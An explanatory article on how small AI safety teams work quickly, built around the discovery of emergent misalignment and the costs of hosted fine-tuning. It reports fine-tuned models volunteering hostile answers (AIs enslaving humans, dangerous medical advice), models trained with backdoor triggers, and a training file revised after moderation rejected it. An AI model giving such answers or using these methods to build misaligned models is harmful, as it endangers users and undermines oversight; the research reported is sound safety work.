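# Why very small AI safety teams can move fast

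## What is a very small safety team, and what does it mean to say it moves fast?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm that nobody intended. The technical side of the field works on the systems themselves, while the other side works on policy and public argument. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey, describes the technical side as work against "large unintended negative effects on the world" from future systems, and leaves out deliberate misuse, law and strategy. Many of the experiments involve large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text and respond to requests with text.

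AI safety is a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from about 400 in total three years earlier. The most capable models come from frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which also employ safety researchers. Yet some of the most discussed safety findings of 2025 and 2026 came from groups of a few people outside these companies.

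### What an experiment looks like

In the simplest experiments, researchers ask a finished model questions. Owain Evans, who directs a Berkeley non-profit called Truthful AI, described one in a 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. His team asked Claude models for the probability that the "AI bubble" would burst, then asked again with the user saying he was thinking of investing in Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The models tended to give a lower probability the second time. Any mention of an investment could have changed the number, so the team also tried the question with Google and with OpenAI in Anthropic's place, and the shift did not appear. Much of the research depends on such comparisons, called controls, because a language model will give some odd answer to almost any question.

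A team can run an experiment like this without training anything. It needs only an API, an interface that lets outside users run a model on its owner's servers.

Other experiments first fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The experimenter prepares a file of requests and answers, trains the model on it, and then asks the model about something else. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with undisclosed security flaws, and the resulting model gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. As controls, they fine-tuned on other datasets, such as the same kind of code without the flaws. Repeating the training and the questions also matters. Evans points out that two copies of a model can turn out differently after training on identical data, and that a single model can answer the same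 question well one time and badly the next.

Some companies sell fine-tuning through an API, so the experimenter never holds the model. With open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters. Some projects need the parameters themselves because an ordinary API returns text but not the model's internal state. In 2025, for example, Evans's group worked on what it calls activation oracles, language models with extra training in describing a model's internal state in plain words. Evans rates the first results as mixed because the oracle always produced well-formed sentences, but some were false.

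Frontier labs can do all of this. They can also study how their commercial models are trained, which outside groups mostly can't do. Evans says his team lacks the labs' "post-training" tools, which turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, and that this makes some questions about good character in models harder to study.

When a project works, the researchers usually post a preprint, which is a paper released before peer review. They often add a blog post for people who won't read the paper. The emergent misalignment preprint came out in February 2025, and *Nature* published a reviewed version eleven months later, in January 2026.

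### A working definition

A very small team, in what follows, is up to about ten people who work on one line of research under one lead.

The definition applies to a working unit regardless of its employer, so frontier labs can contain very small teams too. Arb Research lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, nearly all with a single named head, and the company's 2025 output includes a paper on introspection in language models by one author, Jack Lindsey. Comparing "a small team" with "a frontier lab" therefore mixes two differences, size and employer. A five-person team inside a lab should have much of the same advantage as outside groups if those groups are quick because few people have to agree, but not if they are quick because no product launch interrupts them.

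Small teams are common in AI safety. In the table that accompanies *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, about fifty of the roughly 67 active technical organisations have ten or fewer people, although the fifteen larger ones have over half of the total staff. Most of the small organisations have not produced a famous result, and any explanation of why small teams do well has to be consistent with that.

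### Truthful AI

Truthful AI is the group that comes up most often in this discussion. Evans, who previously held posts at Oxford and the research non-profit Ought, runs it. His page from September 2025 names two colleagues there, Jan Betley and James Chua, and the field count also lists three full-time equivalents. Betley spent more than a decade as a software developer before moving to AI safety in 2023, according to *Truthful AI*, MATS's page for applicants to its funded and mentored research fellowship.

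Its money has come largely from grants for a stated research purpose, paid through other charities. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended three grants totalling $443,716 for Evans's work on whether models have situational awareness (roughly, whether a model can tell what it is and what circumstances it is in). The grants went to three host organisations and covered salaries, office space and computing. A larger grant, to Effective Ventures Foundation USA, supported "a new AI safety research group" under Evans. Open Philanthropy listed this grant at $838,620 at one point and at $1,171,120 by February 2025, and the foundation Good Ventures listed it at $1,652,076 by July 2025. These look like successive totals for one grant, so adding them would count the same dollars more than once.

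Evans lists nine papers from 2025, up to September, on which he is an author. They include the emergent misalignment paper, which was selected for a talk at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, and a paper on "subliminal learning", in which one model passes traits to another through data that looks meaningless, such as strings of numbers. The activation oracle work is also from 2025. The study of biased answers about Anthropic, which the group calls "value leakage", followed in 2026 and covered models as recent as Claude Fable and GPT-5.5.

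Evans, Betley and Chua had other co-authors on eight of the nine papers they put out in nine months, so the total overstates how much the three produced by themselves. The exception is a paper about whether the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model reflects how it reaches its answers. Betley or Chua is an author on six of the nine. Evans is the only one of the three on the rest, which include a position paper with a long list of signatories from across the field.

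### Other teams, and a few larger ones

The same field count gives a rough scale for comparison.

| Organisation | Main work | Full-time equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | what happens inside models (interpretability) | 2 |
| Truthful AI | unexpected behaviour in language models | 3 |
| Aether | safety of language models | 3 |
| Geodesic | monitoring models' written reasoning | 4 |
| Palisade Research | AI and security | 6 |
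| Timaeus | interpretability | 8 |
| LawZero | an alternative, non-agentic kind of AI | 10 |
| Apollo Research | tests for dangerous behaviour | 19 |
| METR | tests of what models can do | 31 |
| Anthropic | safety research inside a frontier lab | 40 |

Geodesic is a useful comparison because it started only in 2025. It studies the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, a subject that a handful of people can work on from outside a lab. Timaeus, which started in 2023, is close to the upper end of the definition.

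LawZero is a borderline case. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy. With 15 researchers it is too large to qualify as very small, but it just qualifies on the field count from three months later. Its funding is about eighteen times the largest figure on record for the Truthful AI grant. It also aims to build a new kind of system, a "Scientist AI" that gives transparent, probabilistic reasoning and does not act on its own, which is unlikely to produce a striking result as quickly as questioning an existing model.

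Apollo Research has grown large enough to have posts that a group of three has no room for. Its *Team* page lists a chief operating officer, a head of security, a head of AI governance and policy researchers alongside the scientists. Truthful AI gets some of the same services from other organisations. A charity received its grant, and it works from Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley with about 18 staff of its own. Many of its junior researchers come through fellowships. The figure of three excludes these researchers and the staff of the charity and Constellation.

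### Why nobody agrees on the headcount

The emergent misalignment paper illustrates the difficulty. The slides for its ICML talk list eight authors, and only Betley and Evans give Truthful AI as an affiliation. The others give University College London, the Center on Long-Term Risk, Warsaw University of Technology, the University of Toronto and the UK's AI Security Institute, and one is independent. Three of the eight share first authorship, and two of those three are from outside the group. The *Nature* version has nine authors. Four of the original eight are also in the table of junior researchers Evans has mentored, including Betley, whom he mentored before Betley joined the staff.

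The team behind that paper had two, eight or nine people, depending on who is counted. Evans lists eight mentees for 2025, which with the three staff makes eleven people around the group that year, just over the limit for a very small team. They were not all on one project, which is why the definition is tied to a line of research.

The word "outside" needs the same care. Sam Marks of Anthropic co-wrote the subliminal learning paper, and its first two authors, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, had moved to Anthropic by the time Evans drew up his table.

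Counts of whole organisations are no more reliable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found many of the organisations it lists with an AI search tool and estimated their staff from their websites. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley replied that the center's entry of 10 was a major undercount and suggested 18. Another, from a Cambridge centre on the policy list, thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on the relevant questions. At the big companies, the count depends almost entirely on what one calls safety. Arb Research guesses that over 500 people, "in some sense", work on adjusting finished models so that they behave as intended, which would nearly equal the *Field Growth Analysis* total for the whole technical field. The figures in the table are good enough to tell a group of four from a group of forty, but too rough for calculating papers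 per head.

### Three kinds of speed

"Fast" can refer to three different intervals.

Time to first result is the time between having an idea and seeing whether it works. It may be only hours for a question that can be tested through an API. For a fine-tuning experiment, it includes making the dataset and training the model, and for a project like activation oracles, it includes inventing the method.

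Time to publication runs from that first result to a public paper or post. Most of that time goes to controls, repeat runs, writing and any approval an employer requires. Work often continues after release, so the end point is not exact. In their slides, for example, Betley and colleagues mark several experiments as done after the conference submission.

Time to uptake is the time from publication until other people use the result or build on it. Follow-up papers by the same authors don't count. For example, Evans told 80,000 Hours that by 2026 researchers at Anthropic had done further work on activation oracles, and that improved open-source versions produced fewer false descriptions.

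A condition may shorten one of these intervals but not the others. Cheap computing helps a researcher test an idea within a day, but it doesn't speed up a company's legal review of the draft. Publishing a result as a blog post can save months of waiting without making the experiment any faster, and the result can be public for a year before anyone uses it.

Some of the three intervals are also harder to measure than others. A preprint shows its release date but seldom includes when somebody had the idea or first saw the effect, so evidence on the early stages depends mainly on what researchers remember and choose to tell. Output per year is a poor substitute because a group that runs six projects at once can post a paper every two months even if each one takes a year. Truthful AI is well placed to work this way because it has mentees and outside co-authors.

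### The explanations on offer

Practitioners and observers have put forward, in one form or another, the following reasons why very small teams can move fast.

- Outside researchers can rent, fine-tune or download capable models for little money, so a good experiment no longer requires a frontier lab's computers.
- Few people need to agree, which leaves less time lost to meetings, handovers and waiting.
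- An experienced lead with good research taste, meaning judgement about which problems, experiments and anomalies are worth pursuing, keeps the team off unpromising work.
- Outside teams have no product launches to serve and no company review to pass before they publish.
- Small grants with loose conditions let a team start a project, or drop one, without asking again.
- Fellowships such as MATS supply funded newcomers and a fixed date by which they need something to show.
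- AI coding agents, programs that write and run code on request, now do work for which a small team once had to hire engineers.
- Preprints, blog posts and social media put a result in front of readers within days.
- Luck and selection do much of the work: dozens of small teams try many things, and people remember the few that succeeded.

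## How did one small team find emergent misalignment?

Three of the people who found emergent misalignment have described how it happened, which makes it the best-documented discovery by a very small safety team. They were working on a different question when they found it.

In 2024 Truthful AI was studying whether language models can describe their own habits. The researchers fine-tuned a model on some behaviour without naming it, then asked the model about itself. In one experiment the training examples never used words like "risk", but they always favoured a gamble over a safe sum, such as a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model then described its approach to decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking".

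Betley and his co-authors submitted an early version of *Tell Me About Yourself* to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, for its 1 October 2024 deadline. ICLR later accepted the paper. The team could have released the preprint soon after submitting, but they chose to run more experiments first and released it in January 2025.

### From a shelved test to a hostile answer

One of those experiments used insecure code. Evans told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP in 2025 that the team wanted another behaviour for its self-awareness tests. He said he suggested a set of secure and insecure coding answers from *Sleeper Agents*, an older Anthropic paper. The first attempt failed because OpenAI's moderation check rejected the training file. Betley spent the month after the ICLR deadline on other work, then came back to the test, and OpenAI accepted a revised file.

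The new model wrote insecure code and could report that it did. When the researchers asked it to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, it answered 15. Betley also asked it to rate its alignment with human values, and it gave much lower ratings than the original GPT-4o. Quanta Magazine reports a score of 40 out of 100.

Betley mentioned this to his wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology. She suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. They moved on to innocuous questions, such as a request for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some tries they got a plainly hostile answer. The model also said that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a bored user to take expired medicine. Sztyber-Betley says "our jaws dropped" as she recalls the evening of the first findings in Science in Poland's *Advanced AI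 models can develop hidden ‘toxic’ behaviour, researcher warns*.

The napalm request turned out to be a poor test. It checks whether a model will help with something harmful when a user asks, and later experiments showed that this model still refused most such requests. The model was unusual because it volunteered harm nobody had asked for. The team found the effect because they kept testing after the model passed the obvious check.

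Evans dates the discovery to November 2024. The paper was public by 25 February 2025, when the blogger Simon Willison (2025) quoted its abstract, so publication took about twelve to seventeen weeks. It is harder to say how long the first result took. The insecure-code test had sat in a backlog for at least a month, but once the model existed, Betley only had to type questions into OpenAI's test page.

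### What the finished experiment found

Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant replies with code that has a security flaw, without warning the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time on new coding requests. The team then asked it open-ended questions on other subjects, repeating each question many times, and had another model score the answers.

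On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The bad behaviour tended to show up on these questions, so the figure is a poor guide to the rate on questions in general. On a larger preregistered set, which the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The 20% figure is better known, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for the journal version, gives only that one.

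When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the model might list leading Nazis on one run and Gandhi and Martin Luther King on the next. Evans doesn't think anyone should expect even a thoroughly malicious model to give misaligned answers every time, because it could answer a neutral question pleasantly.

The case that the flawed code caused this depends on the control models, which show that training on code doesn't produce the effect by itself. Betley and colleagues report no misalignment in the control model trained on the same requests with sound code. Evans told Filan the rate was 1 or 2%, and suggested that any narrow training makes answers to unrelated questions a bit more random.

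For another control, the team kept the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on this data showed no misalignment in the main tests either. So the flaws matter, but so does whether the assistant is hiding them from a user who didn't ask for them.

The team also compared the insecure-code model with a jailbroken one, which had been trained to stop refusing harmful requests. The jailbroken GPT-4o accepted such requests far more often than the insecure-code model but rarely gave hostile answers to open-ended questions. The main comparison took 28 training runs, ten for the insecure-code model and six for each of the three controls.

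Evans has since qualified the security-class result, saying in his 80,000 Hours interview (Qureshi, 2026) that changing the request removes the misalignment "for the most part". His group now describes "conditional misalignment", in which a model passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training data.

### Why Evans first thought the model was broken

Evans did not trust the first hostile answers. Heavy fine-tuning on one narrow task can leave a model incoherent on everything else, and a model that answers more or less at random will sometimes produce something vile. Such damage was a more mundane explanation than a change of character, and at that stage it fit the answers equally well. Evans also would have expected the model to stay helpful and harmless on normal questions outside coding because, as he explained in a forum comment, fine-tuning through OpenAI's API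 is generally good at preserving what a model can do beyond the training examples.

The controls could show whether training had simply broken the model. If it had, the secure-code version should have gone wrong about as often as the insecure-code version, since their training was almost the same, but it did not. The security-class version is an even closer comparison because its training answers were identical to the insecure ones.

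General ability tests supported the same conclusion. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the insecure-code model scored only slightly lower than before. Its score fell more on a coding test, which Evans thinks is probably because it was trained to write bad code.

All the fine-tuned models, including the controls, were less coherent than the original GPT-4o. Evans accepts this, and told a critic on the forum to compare the insecure-code model with the controls. That seems right, because a comparison with the original model alone can't distinguish malice from a general loss of coherence.

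This checking probably took much of the time between November and February. The surprising answer came quickly, but without the controls, the team would have had no good reply to anyone who said the model was just malfunctioning.

### Who suggested what

Betley and Evans both describe a self-awareness study, a low rating and then a follow-up, but they differ on who did what. Betley posted a short account on X around the time of the paper's release, and the blogger thezvi quotes it in *On Emergent Misalignment*. Evans gave his account to Filan months later.

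Evans credits Betley with first noticing the phenomenon and himself with choosing the dataset. He says Betley became curious about the low alignment rating, wondered whether the model really was misaligned and began trying open-ended questions. Betley says Sztyber-Betley suggested checking. She doesn't claim that credit in Science in Poland's *Narrow AI tuning can trigger harmful behavior, Warsaw study finds*, where she says only that "we began investigating further". Evans remembers the dinner-party question as the one that revealed the misalignment, while Betley remembers the question about humans and AIs.

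A more important difference between Evans's and Betley's accounts is why Betley asked the model about its alignment. Evans presents the question as a natural part of the study, one more thing that a model might know about itself. Betley has said he doesn't know why he asked it, because the point of the experiment was to ask about the code. Betley typed the question, so his memory of his motive should count for more. But his project consisted of asking models about themselves, which made a stray question of that kind much more likely than in a project about, say, coding ability.

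The team had another clue, though Evans isn't sure when they noticed it. They had trained a model with a backdoor, meaning that it was trained to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Other models with backdoors were more likely than their controls to say that they had one. This model was less likely to say so, and its answer could change when the researchers threatened a large penalty for lying. Filan had guessed from the papers that this was how the team came to suspect the model, and Evans thought this clue might have come first.

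All three call the finding an accident. Betley described it to Quanta Magazine as "totally accidental", and a slide from the ICML talk by Betley and colleagues is headed "A coincidental discovery". Betley also credits OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which made it easy to change an experiment and quickly rerun it. Evans gives more weight to Betley's curiosity and the other authors' work.

### Which explanation fits which step

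The table sets the general explanations for small teams' speed against this one case.

| Explanation | Step it could account for | Support in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, easy access to models | Retrying the failed test; running the controls | Betley credits the convenience of OpenAI's service |
| Few people to consult | Moving from a low self-rating to open-ended questions | Betley told one colleague and they tried her suggestion |
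| The lead's research taste | Choosing the code data; doubting the first result | Evans describes both |
| No launches or company review | Holding back a finished paper for more experiments | Neither Betley nor Evans mentions it |
| Flexible grants | Paying for those extra months | Neither mentions it |
| Fellowships | Supplying people for the follow-up work | Indirect: Evans had mentored four of the eight authors |
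| AI coding agents | No step in particular | Neither mentions them |
| Fast informal publication | Reaching readers by February 2025 | The release dates |
| Luck | Asking about alignment; getting a hostile answer early | All three call the finding accidental |

Being able to fine-tune GPT-4o mattered for more than saving money, because Betley found the effect much stronger in GPT-4o than in any open-weight model the team tried. According to Quanta Magazine, the smaller GPT-4o mini didn't show it at all unless the question asked for code. The team also needed examples of insecure code, which it adapted from Anthropic's work. This small outside team was fast partly because OpenAI had already built the model and Anthropic had already built the examples it started from.

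Evans's research taste can't have let him predict the result. He picked the code data for another purpose, and he told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no theory that predicted this kind of spread. Before releasing the paper, the team also asked researchers to rate how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible findings, with the real ones mixed in. According to Evans, as quoted by thezvi, they rated the real results highly surprising. Evans calls this a "little survey", so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole, but it counts against later claims that the result was obvious. If taste helped, it helped him set up a line of work where odd answers would turn up, and then be suspicious of them.

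The evidence that the team benefited from needing little coordination is weaker than it looks. Betley could act on his wife's suggestion without asking permission, but a researcher at a frontier lab can also ask a model a few questions after talking to a colleague. Nothing in the accounts would obviously have led a larger organisation to stop the work. Larger organisations could certainly take it up, since within four months Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

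Evans doubts that the effect was hard to find. He told Filan that people could presumably have noticed it before November 2024, and that OpenAI could in principle have published it about the original GPT-4, although he hadn't tested that model. Many researchers had access as good as Betley's, and OpenAI's staff had better, so access made the experiment possible but doesn't explain why nobody else had run it. The remaining explanations are the team's habit of questioning models about themselves, its willingness to follow up a strange reply, and luck. Betley thinks there was a lot of luck, and he can list several points at which the team might have missed the effect.

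## How much does cheap access to capable models explain?

Betley found emergent misalignment using hosted fine-tuning. He uploaded a file of examples to OpenAI, which trained the model on its own machines, so he didn't need any servers. This let a very small group run the experiment at a price almost any research group could afford.

### How a hosted fine-tuning job runs

On OpenAI's service, a job goes through these steps.

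1. The researcher prepares a text file of example conversations, each with a request and the reply that the model should learn to give.
2. OpenAI checks the format of the uploaded file and screens it for content that breaks its usage policies.
3. The researcher picks a base model and a few settings, such as the number of passes through the file, or leaves the settings to OpenAI.
4. OpenAI's servers split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and train the model on a few examples at a time.
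5. The researcher gets a name for the new model and uses it to send the model questions through the API.

In step 4, the model reads a request and assigns a probability to each possible next token of the reply. The training program compares these probabilities with the reply in the file. For a request x and a reply made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it tries to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

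L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the tokens in the example. For each batch of examples, the program computes the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. It then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss measures only how well the model imitates the examples and has no term for security or malice, so the hostility Betley saw was a side effect of learning to copy insecure code.

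OpenAI opened this service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models.

### How LoRA lets customers share a server

Changing every parameter of a large model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of new ones.

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Take one such matrix, W, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning can change all d × k numbers in it. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

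W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the researcher chooses, and α scales the add-on. Training adjusts only the r × (d + k) numbers in A and B. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 32, that is about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or one sixty-fourth as many. Rank 32 is a common choice. Two follow-ups to the emergent misalignment work, *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), use it.

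B normally starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins. Training only the add-on saves more memory than its size suggests, because the usual training methods store several extra numbers for every parameter they adjust.

LoRA also lets many customers share one copy of the model. The server can run a mixed batch of their examples through the shared W together, then apply each customer's own A and B. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a hundred separately fine-tuned copies would need 6,400 gigabytes. If each add-on is a sixty-fourth of the model's size, one copy and a hundred add-ons need about 164 gigabytes. Real jobs also need working memory, which makes the saving proportionally smaller. Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning, says it uses LoRA because many training runs can share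 the same pool of computers, which lowers the cost of each run.

A shortcut like LoRA could distort an experiment. Emergent misalignment might appear only because LoRA makes a crude, general change when it can't make a precise one. Ed Turner, Anna Soligo and their co-authors tested this in 2025 by fine-tuning all the parameters of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Up to 36% of its answers were still misaligned, so LoRA can't be the cause.

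### Fixed services and Tinker

On OpenAI's service, the customer chooses the data and a few settings, and OpenAI runs its own training algorithm. Tinker, the service that Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, gives the customer control of the algorithm too. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes three main commands:

- `forward_backward` runs a batch of examples through the model and computes the gradient.
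- `optim_step` uses the gradient to update the LoRA add-on.
- `sample` has the current version of the model write text.

The researcher writes a short program that issues these commands in whatever order the experiment needs. The program can run on an ordinary laptop, while Thinking Machines manages the GPUs (the chips that do the training) and handles hardware failures. Ordinary fine-tuning repeats the first two commands. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own answers, the program calls `sample` first, scores the answers, and trains on them. A team studying emergent misalignment could call `sample` every few steps to see when the first hostile answers appear.

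Customers can also replace the loss, which a service with a fixed algorithm doesn't allow. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* documents a version of `forward_backward` that accepts the customer's own loss formula, based on the probabilities the model gives to each token. A team could use it to train a model to write insecure code while penalising any change in its answers on other subjects, to test whether the model can learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned.

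Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit and one of Tinker's first users, used it to train the open-weight model Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning on tasks in "AI control", the study of how to use a model safely even if it can't be trusted. In December 2025, Tinker opened to everyone and added Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Few small teams could run a model of that size on their own hardware.

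The extra control helps only with experiments that need it, and it gives the researcher more details to get wrong. The original emergent misalignment experiment needed only the standard algorithm.

### The price of one experiment

The training cost of an experiment is a simple product:

cost = examples × tokens per example × passes × price per token × number of runs

Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. Suppose each example has 400 tokens and training uses each one once, as it did for the GPT-4.1 models in *Self-Modeling Interventions*. That makes 2.4 million tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-4o training at $25 per million tokens in September 2026, so one run costs about $60. The team's main comparison took 28 runs, counting repeats and controls. If all of them used files of the same size, the total is $1,680.

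The table repeats the sum for other models, with prices from OpenAI and from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*.

| Model | Host | Price per million training tokens | One run | 28 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro (2.8 trillion parameters) | Thinking Machines | $32.00 | $76.80 | $2,150 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | $25.00 | $60.00 | $1,680 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | $5.00 | $12.00 | $336 |
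| Kimi-K2.6 (1 trillion parameters) | Thinking Machines | $4.84 | $11.62 | $325 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Thinking Machines | $0.737 | $1.77 | $50 |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking Machines | $0.44 | $1.06 | $30 |

Other hosts charge similar amounts for open-weight models. Prime Intellect's *Models & Pricing* lists prices from $0.06 per million training tokens for the smallest model to $4.00 for the largest.

Testing the models costs less than training them. Suppose the team asks each of the 28 models eight questions, 100 times each, and each answer runs to 300 tokens. At OpenAI's price of $15 per million output tokens from a fine-tuned GPT-4o, the 22,400 answers cost about $100. If the team then scores the answers with an ordinary GPT-4o, which processes each one twice at 500 tokens a pass, that adds roughly $56. The whole experiment costs a little over $1,800.

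Doubling the length of the examples would double the training cost, and the total leaves out trial runs and abandoned ideas. Even so, the total is about 0.1% of the largest recorded figure for Truthful AI's main grant, and some teams pay less because they receive free computing credits.

A team that rents its own GPU can train small models for even less. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reports that each of its training runs took 20 to 75 minutes on a single high-end GPU. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, each run would cost about $1 to $4. Huynh (2026) says in *Tinker Model Pricing* that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw GPU time for small models, though he was writing for a cloud company that sells its own computing. A team that pays the difference saves the hours of setting up and repairing the machine.

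The cost of a single run affects speed more than the total cost does. A researcher who has an odd idea in the morning can test it for $60, or $2 on a smaller model, and look at the answers that afternoon without having to write a proposal.

These figures also suggest that computing had little effect on how long the emergent misalignment paper took. At 75 minutes each, 28 runs would take 35 hours one after another. Jobs on GPT-4o may be slower, but a team can run several at once. The runs would take up only a small part of the twelve weeks or more between the discovery and the preprint, so even cheaper computing would hardly have sped up the paper.

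### Evans's two claims from 2024

Evans argued for this way of working before his group found emergent misalignment. In a 2024 interview with Michaël Trazzi, rebroadcast in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Leading Indicators of AI Danger*, he called fine-tuning through OpenAI's API "probably an underrated resource". He said many researchers avoided it because they couldn't see exactly what OpenAI did to the model. His answer was to run similar experiments on open models and learn from experience how closely the results agree.

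He also thought people overrated the need for "industrial scale compute" in safety research. In his view, very few of the good safety papers of the preceding years had used a lot of compute, even among those from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. He allowed for exceptions, such as training sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into parts that people can interpret. He said the companies still had an advantage in their excellent researchers and engineers.

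Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports him, as none of the following projects needed a frontier lab's data centre. Turner, Soligo and their co-authors used open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. *Self-Modeling Interventions* used OpenAI's API and two open models of 32 and 36 billion parameters, and repeated its training with five random seeds. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) used the University of Oxford's shared computing facility.

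However, these papers are a biased sample because they all follow up a finding that was cheap to produce. Outside teams also choose questions they can afford to study, and their papers can't show what they would have learned with a hundred times the computing power. Evans's 2024 claim holds up best for research on how a small change affects a finished model, and less well for questions that require the labs' own post-training tools.

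Even with the insecure-code experiment, cheap access gave no particular team an advantage, since most of the fifty or so very small safety organisations could have afforded to run it. Hosted fine-tuning let more people try such experiments, which made it more likely that someone would discover the effect by accident.

The models also had to be capable enough. Evans described an earlier experiment in which his group fine-tuned models on pairs of numbers from a hidden function, such as 3x + 1, with one pair per training example, and then asked them to write the function as code. GPT-3.5 struggled with some of these tasks, and GPT-4 did much better, even though the team had tuned its settings for GPT-3.5. With a tiny model, he said, "you might just get no signal", so a team that could afford only tiny models might have missed the effect.

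### Closed APIs and open-weight models

The choice between a closed API and an open-weight model involves several trade-offs.

| | Closed fine-tuning API (OpenAI) | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment from insecure code | about 20% of answers to the selected questions (GPT-4o) | about 6% (Qwen-Coder-32B, the best open result at first) |
| Model's internal state | hidden | fully visible |
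| Repeating someone else's experiment | depends on OpenAI keeping the model and the service | possible for anyone with the files |
| Moderation of training data | OpenAI can reject a file | none if the team trains the model itself |
| Most capable model available for training | GPT-4.1, from April 2025 | newer and larger models, up to 2.8 trillion parameters on Tinker |
| Withdrawal | OpenAI can end access for everyone | a host can drop a model, but copies remain |

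The difference in strength probably mattered most for the discovery. The open Qwen-Coder model gave misaligned answers less than a third as often as GPT-4o, and about a third of its answers were incoherent. If Betley had asked that model a few questions and got one misaligned reply among many incoherent ones, he would have had good reason to attribute it to damage from training.

Later work showed that the weakness came largely from the training data. Turner, Soligo and their co-authors replaced the insecure code with ordinary text, such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. A standard 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on this text gave misaligned answers up to about 40% of the time, and fewer than 1% of its answers were incoherent. They found the effect in every model they tried, the smallest of which had half a billion parameters.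 A Llama model with one billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time. Google's Gemma models were harder to misalign.

Sceptics reply that this is a different and easier result. Bad medical advice and the test questions are both plain English conversations in which a user wants guidance, so the misbehaviour doesn't have to spread as far as it does from computer code. The team answers that recommending the wrong vitamin is still very different from telling someone to murder their husband. Both points seem fair. The text experiments show that small models can generalise from one kind of harmful advice to others, but they don't explain why GPT-4o made the larger leap from code so much more readily.

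Researchers first noticed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, when they weren't looking for it. Once people knew what to look for and could design data to bring it out, small open models were enough to study it. A team that wants to explain a known effect can therefore work with much weaker models than a team hoping to notice a new one.

Open models then allow experiments that no outsider can do on GPT-4o. Turner, Soligo and their co-authors looked for the smallest change that would still cause misalignment. They trained a rank-1 LoRA add-on on a single matrix in layer 24 of a 48-layer Qwen model. A rank-1 add-on can only push that layer's output along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the input. The altered model still gave misaligned answers between 9.5% and 21.5% of the time, depending on the training data. They also released the trained models, and other researchers reran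 the tests and reported problems.

Experiments on a closed service are harder to check. *Self-Modeling Interventions* trained GPT-4.1 with settings that OpenAI chose automatically. The models can also stop working without warning. In *Gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini family fine-tuned models failing* (2026), a customer on OpenAI's forum reported that on 19 February every request to the company's fine-tuned GPT-4o models began to fail, while the original models still worked.

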